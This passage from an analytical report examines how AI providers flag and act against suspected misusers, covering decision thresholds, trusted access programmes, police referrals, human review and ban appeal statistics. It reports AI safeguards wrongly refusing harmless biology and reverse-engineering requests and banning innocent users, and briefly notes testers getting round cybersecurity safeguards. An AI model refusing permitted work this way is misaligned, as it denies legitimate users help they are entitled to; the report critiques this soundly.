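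Testing account flags for group differences requires much larger samples because their false positive rates should be far below 10%. A provider would need about 23,500 accounts that it knows are innocent in each group to reliably detect a difference between false positive rates of 0.1% and 0.2%. The vetted members of trusted access programmes could help too, though there may not be enough of them.

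Test prompts can measure errors without anyone having to decide which users are innocent. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* separates 144 harmless biology prompts, which a model should always answer, from 149 dual-use prompts, which it should answer only for verified researchers. Because refusing a dual-use prompt may be correct policy, a combined refusal rate would not show how many of the refusals biologists get are mistakes that the provider could fix by improving its classifier. But test prompts have no account history, so they can test only part of the system.

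The hardest part of comparing error rates is finding out who belongs to which group. ProPublica could compare Black and white defendants because the sheriff's office had recorded everyone's race. An AI provider can see a user's language and usually guess their country, but it may know their occupation only if they mention it, and it generally has no record of their race or religion. Many users would rather not share that information, particularly with a company that is also assessing them for misuse.

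The provider could guess a user's race from their name or writing, but wrong guesses make a gap in error rates between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose the true false positive rates in two groups of equal size are 1% and 3%, and the provider assigns 20% of each group to the other. It will measure rates of 1.4% and 2.6%, so a threefold gap looks less than twofold. Guessing would also create a sensitive new record about every user.

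A voluntary survey would be more accurate for those who answer. An outside body could hold the answers, match them with the provider's enforcement records, and give the provider only the totals for each group. Answers from people who have already lost their accounts matter most, but these people may be the least willing to reply. The provider could reduce this problem by inviting a random sample of users when they sign up, before it has flagged any of them.

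## Where to set the threshold and what to do above it

Even if a provider knows the exact probability that an account belongs to a misuser, it still has to decide how high that probability must be before it acts. That threshold depends on how harmful it is to act against a legitimate user and how harmful it is to miss a misuser.

Let p be the probability that the account belongs to a misuser. If the provider acts and the user is innocent, the false positive costs F. If it does nothing and the user is a misuser, the miss costs M. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and doing nothing has an expected cost of pM. The provider should act when:

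pM > (1 − p)F, which rearranges to p > F/(F + M)

If a miss and a false positive are equally harmful, the provider should act when a user's probability of misuse reaches 50%. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false positive, the threshold is 10%, and the provider should act even though nine out of ten users at that level are innocent.

M should include only the harm that acting would have prevented. If a misuser is going to do $10,000 of damage and a restriction would stop 60% of it, M is $6,000.

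### Three responses, three thresholds

The table applies the rule to three responses, using invented costs and a misuser who would do $10,000 of damage if left alone.

| Response | Cost to an innocent user | Harm prevented if the user is a misuser | Threshold, compared with doing nothing | Threshold, compared with the next milder response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short extra check | $1 | $2,000 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
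| Loss of dual-use help | $2,000 | $6,000 | 25% | 33% |
| Permanent ban | $20,000 | $8,000 | 71% | 90% |

A provider that can restrict accounts should use the last column, because it has an option between banning an account and ignoring it. Here, a ban prevents only $2,000 more harm than a restriction that takes away dual-use help, but costs an innocent user $18,000 more. At a risk of 75%, banning the account is better than doing nothing, but restricting it is better than banning it.

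Suppose the provider triggered all three responses at a risk of 33%. An account with a 5% risk would not get the extra check, which would have prevented $100 of expected harm at a cost of less than $1. An account with a 40% risk would be banned, which would prevent $3,200 of expected harm but cause $12,000.

By the same numbers, a detector can be useful even when most of its flags are wrong. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, about 0.2% of Magnet's flags are correct. That is enough to justify a short check, but taking away dual-use help would require a risk more than a hundred times as high.

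A provider also has to apply the rule to each account, not to the average across flagged accounts. If it flags 100 accounts, 40 with a 90% risk and 60 with a 10% risk, its flags are right 42% of the time. That is above the 33% threshold for taking away dual-use help, but the 60 accounts at 10% should keep that help.

Most of these costs fall on other people, so a provider that counts only its own losses will set a different threshold from one that counts everyone's. A security tester who loses dual-use help may lose $2,000 of work, while the provider loses perhaps a $20 subscription. If the provider weighed only that $20 against a $6,000 miss, it would set its threshold at 0.3% instead of 25%. It could also set the threshold too high by ignoring harm to strangers that nobody will trace back to its model.

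### When a miss could be catastrophic

The rule gives tiny thresholds for the worst harms. If taking away dual-use help costs an innocent user $2,000 and would prevent $1 billion of damage by a misuser, the provider should act when the risk that a user is a misuser reaches 1 in 500,000. If the damage is $10 billion, the threshold falls to 1 in 5 million.

If about one user in a million wants to build a biological weapon, an analyst who puts the damage at $1 billion would restrict nobody without some evidence against them. One who puts it at $10 billion would restrict everybody before looking at any scores. Neither is unreasonable, because nobody has good data on the damage from an attack that hasn't happened, and such a low rate of misuse is very hard to measure. Estimates for ordinary fraud can draw on past losses. If two analysts disagree by a factor of two about the damage from fraud,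 the threshold moves from 25% to 14%. That difference is worth debating, but it doesn't determine whether every account is restricted.

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, which looks like the second analyst's choice. The launch also shows that a provider can make a very low threshold tolerable by choosing a response that doesn't affect most people. Someone who never asks about viruses won't notice a block on virology questions, but virologists will, and they need some way to show who they are.

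### What stricter safeguards cost

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that the cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol "block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity" than those for earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that this can hinder harmless users and says it chose to start conservatively and improve with experience.

The word "potentially" matters because blocked requests can include innocent ones. Suppose attackers send 150 requests, and the old safeguards blocked 100 requests, 60 of them from attackers. If the new safeguards block 1,000, the number of blocked requests from innocent users rises from 40 to at least 850. A tenfold increase in blocks could also mean that the old safeguards missed a lot of real misuse. To distinguish these explanations, we would need to know what share of the additional blocks were correct.

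OpenAI reports that the monitor behind these blocks had a recall of 80.6% for cybersecurity and 94.8% for biology on a deliberately difficult test set. Without the false positive rate, these figures aren't enough to judge whether the threshold is in the right place.

The safeguards may also fail to stop skilled attackers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found ways round the cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing before launch, often within hours. It had help that real attackers lack, including the exact wording of OpenAI's policy. OpenAI worked to close the gaps the institute reported, but the institute expected to find similar ones. If skilled attackers can get through, stricter blocking prevents less harm than it seems to, but it still fully affects honest users because they don't try to get round it.

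OpenAI's option to retry a blocked request on a weaker model is a good idea because it makes false positives less harmful, which makes a lower threshold easier to defend.

SecureBio's biology tests, which OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra, show both sides of the trade-off. Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio had marked for refusal, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also failed to allow 4.7% of the harmless ones, up from 1%. If 1 biology request in 1,000 were harmful, a million requests would bring 167 more correct refusals and about 37,000 more wrong ones, or roughly 220 wrong refusals for each additional harmful request stopped. At $5 of wasted time each, that is about $1,100 per harmful request, which seems worth paying if the answer would have brought someone closer to a pandemic virus, but not if it was in a textbook. Because the comparison is between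 two models, part of the difference may not be due to how strict OpenAI chose to be.

### Trusted access

A provider can avoid some of this trade-off by finding out more about the person. Trusted access programmes vet users and give approved users wider access to dual-use help.

Suppose that 5% of honest security testers have trusted access, compared with 0.05% of attackers, who find it harder to pass the vetting. If a user's messages alone suggest a 40% risk that she is an attacker, knowing that she has trusted access lowers that risk to about 0.7%. Knowing that she doesn't have it raises the risk only to 41%, because most honest testers don't have it either.

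Daybreak Blue is the basic tier of Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity programme. The table shows the share of defensive test tasks that two models completed with and without Daybreak Blue.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Astra, standard | GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a program that proves a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Red-teaming (simulated attacks to test defences) | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

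With Blue, both models also completed all the tasks that involved finding, analysing and patching flaws. Astra is much better at hacking than Sol, yet without Blue it proved fewer flaws. The help an ordinary user gets from these models on such tasks therefore depends far more on the safeguards than on the models' ability.

Even with Blue, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of advanced hacking requests. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the programme allows defensive work without allowing everything. Monitoring also continues, as it should, because someone who steals a vetted account gains its access.

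#### Who cannot qualify

The figures for Astra with Blue overstate what most vetted people can now get. According to OpenAI's help page on Daybreak from November 2026, Blue reduces Astra's refusals only inside organisations approved for a higher tier, Daybreak Red. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra requires Red itself. Individuals can't apply for Red, though a few have it as an exception. A freelance tester can therefore pass every check open to her and still face the standard safeguards on OpenAI's strongest models, though she would get fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol.

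Under-18s can't get individual access, and nobody can use Daybreak to serve outside customers, which rules out a security firm that wants to build it into its product. Paying for a large contract doesn't guarantee approval. OpenAI is also restricting access in what it calls high-risk jurisdictions, so an honest tester may not get access because of where she lives. The equivalent programme for biology accepts only organisations, which excludes independent researchers.

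OpenAI weighs, among other things, an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider "cybersecurity ecosystem". This can be a reasonable criterion, because refusing someone who protects a bank may do more damage than refusing someone who protects a village library's website. But it isn't evidence about intent, since the two may be equally honest. A rejection may therefore only mean that OpenAI had more valuable applicants, and OpenAI shouldn't treat it as a sign of risk.

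#### Losing access

A user who loses trusted access goes back to the standard safeguards, and with Astra that would mean going from completing most exploit tasks to almost none. In August 2026, several users reported in the OpenAI community forum thread *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account* that they had passed verification and used Blue for days or weeks, then lost access to it, at first without notice. OpenAI attributed the problem to a technical issue affecting a limited set of users and asked them to verify themselves again.

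That made things worse for some users. One who had held access for more than a month tried again and was found ineligible. Support staff reportedly confirmed that the original loss was OpenAI's fault but said they could not restore the earlier approval or change the new result. Others reported being locked out after three failed attempts. We can't tell from a thread of complaints how common these problems were, but anyone who relies on trusted access to correct the score's mistakes also has to account for errors in the programme itself.

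### Reporting users to the police

Reporting a user to the police is the most serious action a provider can take against them. A provider can reopen an account it closed by mistake, but once it has made a report, it can't control what happens next. It also can't undo a search or an arrest, or the distress of a child who witnesses one.

OpenAI made more than 200 reports to law enforcement between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so that is at most about one report per million users. OpenAI said the reports were helping to disrupt violent plots but did not say how many led to arrests or charges, so their precision is unknown.

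One of the cases it pointed to involved a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. Investigators accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says OpenAI handed over his messages without ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI may have saved a child's life or helped jail an innocent man.

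#### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then an educational assistant and five pupils at her former school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had not told the police.

O'Leary (2026), a vice president at OpenAI, described the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. In June 2025 an automated system flagged the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a report to the police. The Tyee (2026) writes that the conversations involved scenarios of gun violence. After the police named the attacker, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system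 for catching returning users had missed.

British Columbia gives a more damaging version in a lawsuit it filed in September 2026. The province alleges that members of OpenAI's safety team recommended contacting the police and that Sam Altman, its chief executive, and other leaders overruled them (Bot Mutiny, *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026). The province relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, and no court has ruled on the claim. Both versions could be partly true, since staff might have wanted to report an account that didn't meet the written standard. The shooter's conversations would help to settle the question, but British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to share them with the province (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026).

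OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. It still reports users when it sees an "imminent and credible" risk to others, but it no longer requires the user to have discussed a target, a means and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary says that under the new criteria, OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025. Altman apologised for not reporting it, according to DW.

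O'Leary says the work with experts on these criteria began several months before the letter, so it probably started before the shooting. If so, OpenAI was already reconsidering which accounts to report while it had this one on file. It has since promised to review accounts it flagged in the past. Such a review should be routine whenever a provider changes its criteria for serious violence, because people flagged under the old criteria may still pose a threat.

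#### What therapists have to do

Therapists have faced a similar decision for decades. In 1969 a student at the University of California, Berkeley told a psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who held the student briefly and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and the student killed her about two months later.

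In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they conclude, or by the standards of their profession should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. They might, for example, warn the victim or call the police. California later limited therapists' liability to cases in which the patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

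OpenAI's criteria are broader than that, since they don't require a target, and its evidence is usually weaker. A therapist knows the patient, can ask what he meant, and can see him again, while OpenAI's reviewers read text from a stranger who may be writing fiction. OpenAI will therefore tend to make more wrong reports than therapists do, although its reviewers sometimes have months of candid conversation to go on.

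British Columbia asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's federal police] could have prevented the tragedy" (quoted in Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Perhaps it could have, but in the Tarasoff case the victim died even though someone had called the police.

#### Why one missed case can't set the threshold

When reviewers judged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025, they didn't know what its user would do, and they had to judge it alongside others that looked similar. To decide whether to report accounts like it, we need to know how many there were and how many of their users went on to attack someone, but the shooting shows only that at least one did.

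Suppose that a needless police report does $20,000 worth of harm to an innocent user through fear, legal fees and lost time, and that a report about a real attacker has a 50% chance of preventing an attack whose harm we value at $100 million. The threshold for reporting is then about a 1 in 2,500 chance that the user is an attacker. If one in 1,000 accounts that looked as worrying as this one belonged to an attacker, OpenAI should have reported them all. If it was one in 10,000, OpenAI should have reported none of them without further evidence. These numbers are invented, but they show that a very low threshold for police reports can be right, and that we can't tell from the tragedy alone whether OpenAI should have reported all such accounts.

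Ten thousand reports would also be less useful to the police than ten, because an officer with a thousand reports will skim them rather than visit each family and ask about guns.

A provider that lowers its threshold after every missed attack will keep lowering it, because any threshold short of reporting everyone will miss somebody. Wrong reports put much less pressure on the provider to raise it again. A missed attack can lead a province to sue, while a family that had a needless visit from the police may never learn why the officers came. Some mistakes are unavoidable at any threshold, so the Brazilian farmer's acquittal, if it came, would not show that OpenAI reports too many people.

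A single case can still reveal faults that have little to do with the threshold. For example, OpenAI failed to notice a banned user's second account, and it can fix that without reporting any more innocent people.

### Does acting on a score reduce harm?

The threshold rule assumes that acting against a user prevents some harm. If acting prevents none, M is zero, the threshold is 100%, and the provider should not act against any user, however accurate its score is.

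In 2013, Chicago's police tested the Strategic Subjects List, which named 426 people at high risk of gun violence. The list went to local commanders, who were supposed to take preventive action. In *Predictions Put into Practice* (2016), Jessica Saunders, Priscillia Hunt and John Hollywood compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, and the researchers found no effect on the city's homicide trend. But people on the list were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggest that some officers may have used the list to look for suspects in unsolved shootings. It was also unclear what the police should do with the predictions. The study wasn't randomised, so unmeasured differences between the groups may have affected the results.

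A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. The court randomly chose the cases in which the judge received the score. Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported the preliminary results in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023), finding that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later behaviour.

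A score can't reduce harm if it doesn't change anyone's decisions, which seems to be what happened in Wisconsin. That is less of a worry where an AI provider's system blocks replies automatically. Chicago's results are a more relevant warning for providers, because a list of risky people led to more enforcement against them without making them safer. A provider could make the same mistake if it counts blocks, bans and police reports as successes. Success should mean that fewer people get hacked, defrauded or hurt, and no provider seems to have published a study that measures this.

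Some misusers will go elsewhere. Open-weight models are the easiest alternative, because anyone can download one and run it on their computer, where no company sees the requests or scores the user. When OpenAI launched trusted access in February 2026, it expected many models with strong hacking abilities to become widely available soon, including open-weight ones.

Displacement raises the threshold. In the table of invented costs, taking away dual-use help prevents $6,000 of harm, so the threshold for doing this rather than nothing is 25%. If half the misusers switch to an open-weight model and do as much damage with it, the restriction prevents only $3,000 and the threshold rises to 40%. The effect should be large for phishing emails, which many models can write, and small for things only the strongest models can do, such as breaking into well-protected systems unaided. A provider therefore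 has the best case for restricting accounts when its model is more capable than any open-weight model, and should relax the restrictions as open-weight models catch up.

Honest users also switch models. A tester tired of refusals may move to an open-weight model that finds fewer flaws, which would leave her clients slightly less safe.

For violence, the AI's abilities matter less, since someone with a gun doesn't need a model's help to use it. Closing the account mainly stops the provider from seeing what the person writes next. Closing it may still be right if the model was contributing to the person's plans. But a provider worried enough to ban someone for planning violence should decide at the same time whether to tell anyone, because it may not get another chance.

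## Human review and appeals

Reviewers can correct a wrong flag by dismissing it before the provider acts or by reversing the decision on appeal. Both work only if the reviewer's judgment of the account is more accurate than the score, and research on experts gives some reason to doubt that it is.

### Formulas against experts

Meehl's 1954 book, which defined actuarial prediction, also compared it with clinicians' judgement. He found between 16 and 20 studies in which a formula and a group of experts had predicted the same outcomes. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

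William Grove and colleagues repeated the comparison with 136 studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better than the experts in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts did so in 6% to 16%. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas. The experts did relatively worse when their information included an interview, perhaps because interviews are full of vivid details that predict little. Such details may also mislead a reviewer who reads months of someone's conversations.

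Meehl thought experts should sometimes overrule a formula. In his best-known example, a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but the clinician knows that he has just broken his leg. The clinician should overrule the formula because the broken leg is decisive and too rare for anyone to have included it. Similarly, a signed contract for security testing can justify overruling a user's risk score, but a reviewer's feeling that the user writes like a criminal can't.

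*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) seemed to show that people with no expertise could match the COMPAS formula. The study used short descriptions of 1,000 Broward County defendants whom COMPAS had scored, with details such as age and criminal record. Each of 400 people recruited online read 50 descriptions and predicted whether each defendant would be arrested again within two years. The majority vote of the 20 people who saw each description was right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

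Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment under similar conditions and got nearly the same result. Participants in the original experiment learned after every answer whether they had been right, which probably helped by teaching them how common reoffending was. When Lin and colleagues removed this feedback, people did much worse than the algorithms. The algorithms also did better on three other datasets, and when participants and algorithms both had more information about each person.

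Reviewers at an AI provider have a lot of information about each user but rarely learn whether they were right, because a closed account produces no further evidence. People have done badly under these conditions. A provider could give reviewers some feedback by mixing in accounts whose owners it has already vetted, then telling them which of those they got wrong.

The older research doesn't show that providers should leave the decision to a score, though. Its formulas came from records of what people later did, such as whether they were arrested, and AI providers have few records like that. A reviewer also has to interpret a conversation before predicting anything from it, and people may well be better at this than a classifier that reacts to the word "exploit".

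### People with a score in front of them

Most reviewers don't compete with a score. They see the score or the flag first and then decide whether to follow it.

A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score when they set bail, and made release without money bail the default for most defendants. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and over time the judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose. Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) found that judges were more likely to override the default for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. Reviewers at an AI provider may also return to old habits after retraining, so checking their work a month later could give a misleadingly good result.

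In the bail study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it. The 10% who did better seemed to make more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, and to overreact less to striking events.

Evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. Staff there answer calls about suspected child abuse and decide which ones to investigate, with help from a tool that uses county records to score each case from 1 to 20. For a time, a computer fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, compared the scores staff saw with the ones they should have seen. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

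They could do this because they had heard the caller's allegations, which the tool didn't use, and could look up the family's records themselves. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) adds that precision rose after the county introduced the tool, meaning a larger share of the families selected for investigation went on to receive services. That is weaker evidence, because other things may have changed at the same time and the county itself decides who gets services.

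The same report distinguishes two errors people make when they trust a system too much: acting on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it (a commission error) and missing a problem because the system didn't flag it (an omission error). Reviewers who see only flagged accounts can avoid commission errors by reading carefully, but they cannot avoid omission errors, because they never see the misusers the system missed.

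Providers should also have reviewers write down why they overrode a flag. *Betting Against the Odds*, a study of corrections staff in Quebec who overrode risk scores, found combinations of offender characteristics that were associated with overrides, but these didn't reveal the staff's reasoning. Written reasons, such as "client confirmed the contract", would let a provider check later which kinds of override turned out well.

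### When a second look adds information

A reviewer can learn something new from the same text if the classifier misread it. In the OpenAI forum thread *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, tanwe, a recruiter in the security industry, describes pasting candidates' CVs into ChatGPT to sort them. The CVs mentioned "penetration testing" and "exploit development" because the candidates had done such work for clients. OpenAI closed the account for "cyber abuse". If tanwe's description is accurate, anyone who read the conversations with a little care would have seen that they were about job applications.

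OpenAI rejected the recruiter's appeal and wrote that it "will no longer consider additional requests to appeal this case". The recruiter had seen other users quote the same wording and concluded that no person had read the appeal. Identical wording doesn't prove this, because people use templates too, but the recruiter had no way to tell. After the public post, a staff member moved the matter to a support ticket. The thread doesn't show how it ended.

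Rereading helps much less when the text itself is ambiguous. The hired tester and the burglar from the opening example sent much the same messages, so each new reviewer will find them as hard to tell apart as the first did.

Of every 100 accounts flagged by the hypothetical score from the first section, 29 belong to misusers and 71 to innocent users. Suppose the classifier misread 30 of the innocent users, and the other 41 wrote things that a misuser might also write. A careful reviewer who clears the 30 raises precision from 29% to 41%. If the provider then asks the remaining users for evidence, such as a client contract, and clears the 35 innocent users who can supply it, precision rises to 83%. The second step raises precision more, although it requires no great skill at reading conversations. These figures optimistically assume that no misuser fools the reviewer, but contracts are easy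 to forge, and a reviewer may miss a forgery without phoning the client.

Reviewers tend to agree with a flag when they see only the passages that triggered it, know that the system rated the account as dangerous, and have two minutes to decide. The provider can test for this by showing the same account to two groups of reviewers and showing the flag to only one group. If 80% of the reviewers who see the flag conclude that the user is misusing the AI, compared with 40% of those who don't, the flag is influencing many of the verdicts, and the provider shouldn't count them as independent confirmation.

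### Anthropic's ban and appeal figures

Anthropic reports how many accounts it bans, how many appeals it receives and how many bans it overturns. The last three rows of the table are percentages calculated from those numbers. The overturn rate is the share of appeals that succeed.

| | January–June 2025 | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts | 690,000 | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
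| Appeals | 35,000 | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,000 | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Appeals as a share of bans | 5.1% | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Overturn rate | 2.9% | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned bans as a share of all bans | 0.14% | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Bans and appeals both rose almost eightfold between the last two periods, but overturned bans rose about 25-fold. At the earlier overturn rate, Anthropic would have reversed about 13,000 bans in the first half of 2026. It reversed roughly 29,000 more than that, which the growth in bans and appeals doesn't explain.

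We can't tell from three totals why reversals rose. The most obvious explanation is that Anthropic banned more innocent people, but it may also have given its reviewers more time or told them to be more generous. A single large mistake, such as a fault in the system that works out which country a user is in, may have led to many wrongful bans that Anthropic then reversed in bulk. Some of the reversals may also concern bans from the previous period.

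It is tempting to read the last row as an error rate and conclude that Anthropic gets 99.63% of its bans right. That would be correct only if every wrongly banned user appealed, every one of them won, and nobody else did. If no correct bans are overturned, the number of wrongful bans is:

wrongful bans = overturned bans / (a × s)

Here a is the share of wrongly banned users who appeal, and s is the share of their appeals that succeed. The answer depends heavily on both numbers, which Anthropic does not publish.

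| Wrongly banned users who appeal | Their appeals that succeed | Wrongful bans, January–June 2026 | Share of all bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 42,000 | 0.37% |
| 50% | 80% | 105,000 | 0.9% |
| 20% | 50% | 420,000 | 3.7% |
| 5% | 50% | 1.68 million | 15% |

All four rows fit the published figures. The true number could even be below 42,000, since reviewers may reinstate some people who did break the rules, for example because it was a first offence.

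The 11% overturn rate is no better as an estimate. It covers only the 3.5% of bans that led to an appeal, and people who appeal may differ greatly from those who don't. An innocent professional who needs the account for work has a strong reason to appeal, but an innocent student with a free account may just open another one or switch to a competitor. A spammer with 50 closed accounts loses nothing by appealing all of them. Depending on who appeals, the error rate among all bans could be well above or well below 11%.

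Some innocent users may not know how to appeal. *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes a wave of complaints in early November from people who had lost their OpenAI accounts. Many of the accounts had apparently been shared or resold, but some users said they had done neither. OpenAI sends the appeal link in the email announcing the ban, and several people said they had received no email. OpenAI had not explained the closures when the report appeared. According to the report, users also lose their prompts and half-finished projects along with the account. Without their conversations, they will find it hard to explain what they were doing.

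### Bans for many different reasons

Anthropic's wrongful bans, even if counted perfectly, wouldn't give the error rate for misuse, because the company also bans people on other grounds, such as use from an unsupported region. Anthropic (2025) mentioned only violations of its Usage Policy when it published the figures for early 2025, but by January 2026 it listed the other grounds too (Anthropic, 2026). The company had either begun to count more kinds of ban or described the same ones more fully, so the first column of the table may not be comparable with the others.

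Child sexual exploitation is the only harm that Anthropic counts separately on the same page. In the first half of 2026, it sent 15,079 reports to the American clearing house for such cases. If every report had led to a separate ban, those bans would make up 0.13% of the 11.4 million total. Most bans were presumably for something far less serious, such as automated sign-ups, though Anthropic doesn't say.

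The overturn rate also depends on why Anthropic banned the accounts. A user banned because her internet connection seemed to be in an unsupported country can prove where she lives with an electricity bill, whereas a user suspected of planning a cyberattack has no document to disprove it. If regional bans became more common, the overturn rate could have risen without any change in how Anthropic judges misuse.

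Suppose 2% of the bans, or 228,000, were for suspected misuse, and these made up half of the bans that were overturned. Anthropic would then have reversed 9% of its misuse bans and 0.2% of the rest, so the overall figure of 0.37% would not match the rate for either group. Anthropic could fix this by publishing the same three totals for each reason for banning, and it's hard to see how that would help attackers.

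No other AI provider seems to publish figures like these, so we can't say whether an overturn rate of 11% is high. A low rate wouldn't necessarily mean that the original decisions were right, since a provider that rejects every appeal would have a rate of zero. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing figures that it could be criticized for.

### The researcher who took apart a television

In October 2026, OpenAI banned a security researcher known online as log4j, who had used Codex to reverse-engineer the software on Samsung televisions. *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave "cyber abuse" as the reason. At about the same time, other people who had used AI to study their own devices were getting warnings and restrictions. Many of them wanted to remove advertising and tracking from a television or revive a gadget whose maker had abandoned it.

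OpenAI banned the account on 23 October, two days after log4j published the work on the television, and log4j lost about $500 of credit. The researcher said the account had been used only to analyse devices at home, never to find vulnerabilities or write exploits. Three days later, Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote publicly that such blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries". He said that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and was fixing the problem.

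On 3 November, 11 days after the ban, log4j posted a screenshot of an email in which OpenAI apologised and said it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account. This comes from 新智元's Chinese report *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), which reproduces the screenshot. The publicly readable part of Koebler's article, published a week later, covers the ban but does not mention a reinstatement. The evidence that OpenAI restored the account is therefore the user's screenshot, though it fits what Gogineni had said. According to 新智元, the email did not mention reverse engineering or any change of policy.

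Reverse engineering is ambiguous, because an attacker looking for a way to break into a television would also start by taking apart its software. But log4j had described the project publicly before the ban, so a reviewer who searched for it could have found strong evidence of what the work was for. Either nobody searched, or OpenAI's rules at the time gave reviewers no reason to.

Eleven days is a long time to be without a work tool, and log4j had advantages that most banned users lack. The case attracted a lot of attention, and an OpenAI engineer publicly answered critics of the blocks, so it is weak evidence of how long an unknown user with the same complaint would wait. Anthropic restored Belo's 60 accounts in 15 hours, but that case was also in the news.

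Other reports suggest that the underlying fault lasted for weeks. *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering*, by the editorial team of a site about internet privacy, traces the first complaint about a Codex ban to 12 October, when a user lost a four-year-old account after trying a popular reverse-engineering tool. On 2 November, a week after Gogineni said a fix was coming, another developer reported a "cyber abuse" warning for a security review of their own code. OpenAI has not said how many accounts it wrongly restricted. It could estimate the number by searching for other bans with the same stated reason and a similar pattern of use, and correct those without waiting for users to complain.

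### When staff clear an account and the ban stays

Discord, a chat platform, kept thousands of accounts closed in 2026 after its staff had found the users innocent. Its system compares uploaded images with known harmful material, including images of child sexual abuse, and began to mistake ordinary pictures of grids for matches. Dellinger (2026), in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, mentions chessboards and the inventory screen of the game Minecraft. One user said that Discord had permanently suspended them after mistaking a Minecraft screenshot for an abuse image.

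Discord knew that such matches are sometimes wrong, so it had planned to pause the user's uploads while a member of staff looked at the image. According to the company's statement, reproduced in donn's *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*, a bug caused the system to ban the account instead. When staff cleared the user, the same bug stopped the system from lifting the ban. The bug affected about 8,200 accounts between May and early July, and 200 more over the following weekend.

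Discord noticed the fault that weekend, or at least responded to it then, but by its own numbers the weekend was no worse than usual. Even if the fault began on the first day of May, it had been affecting about 130 accounts a day, compared with perhaps 100 a day over the weekend. The weekend differed because one user's post about grid images spread widely on X, according to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*.

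A company watching its overall figures would have been unlikely to spot the problem. Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, so the fault affected about one in 24,000 of them. Many of the 8,200 must have complained, but their appeals would have looked like those of any other banned user claiming to be innocent.

Yet Discord could easily have found the fault in its own records. Its staff had already marked these users as cleared, so a daily search for accounts that were both cleared and banned should have returned thousands of names. AI providers can run the same check for every kind of restriction. Discord says it has reinstated all the affected users, but according to Windows Central, readers dispute this in a note added to Discord's post.

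This was a software failure, so it is not evidence of how well people review images, though the reviewers seem to have done their job. Review can be accurate even when the final outcome is wrong, so a provider has to measure the accuracy of both.

### Suspensions that outsiders can't check

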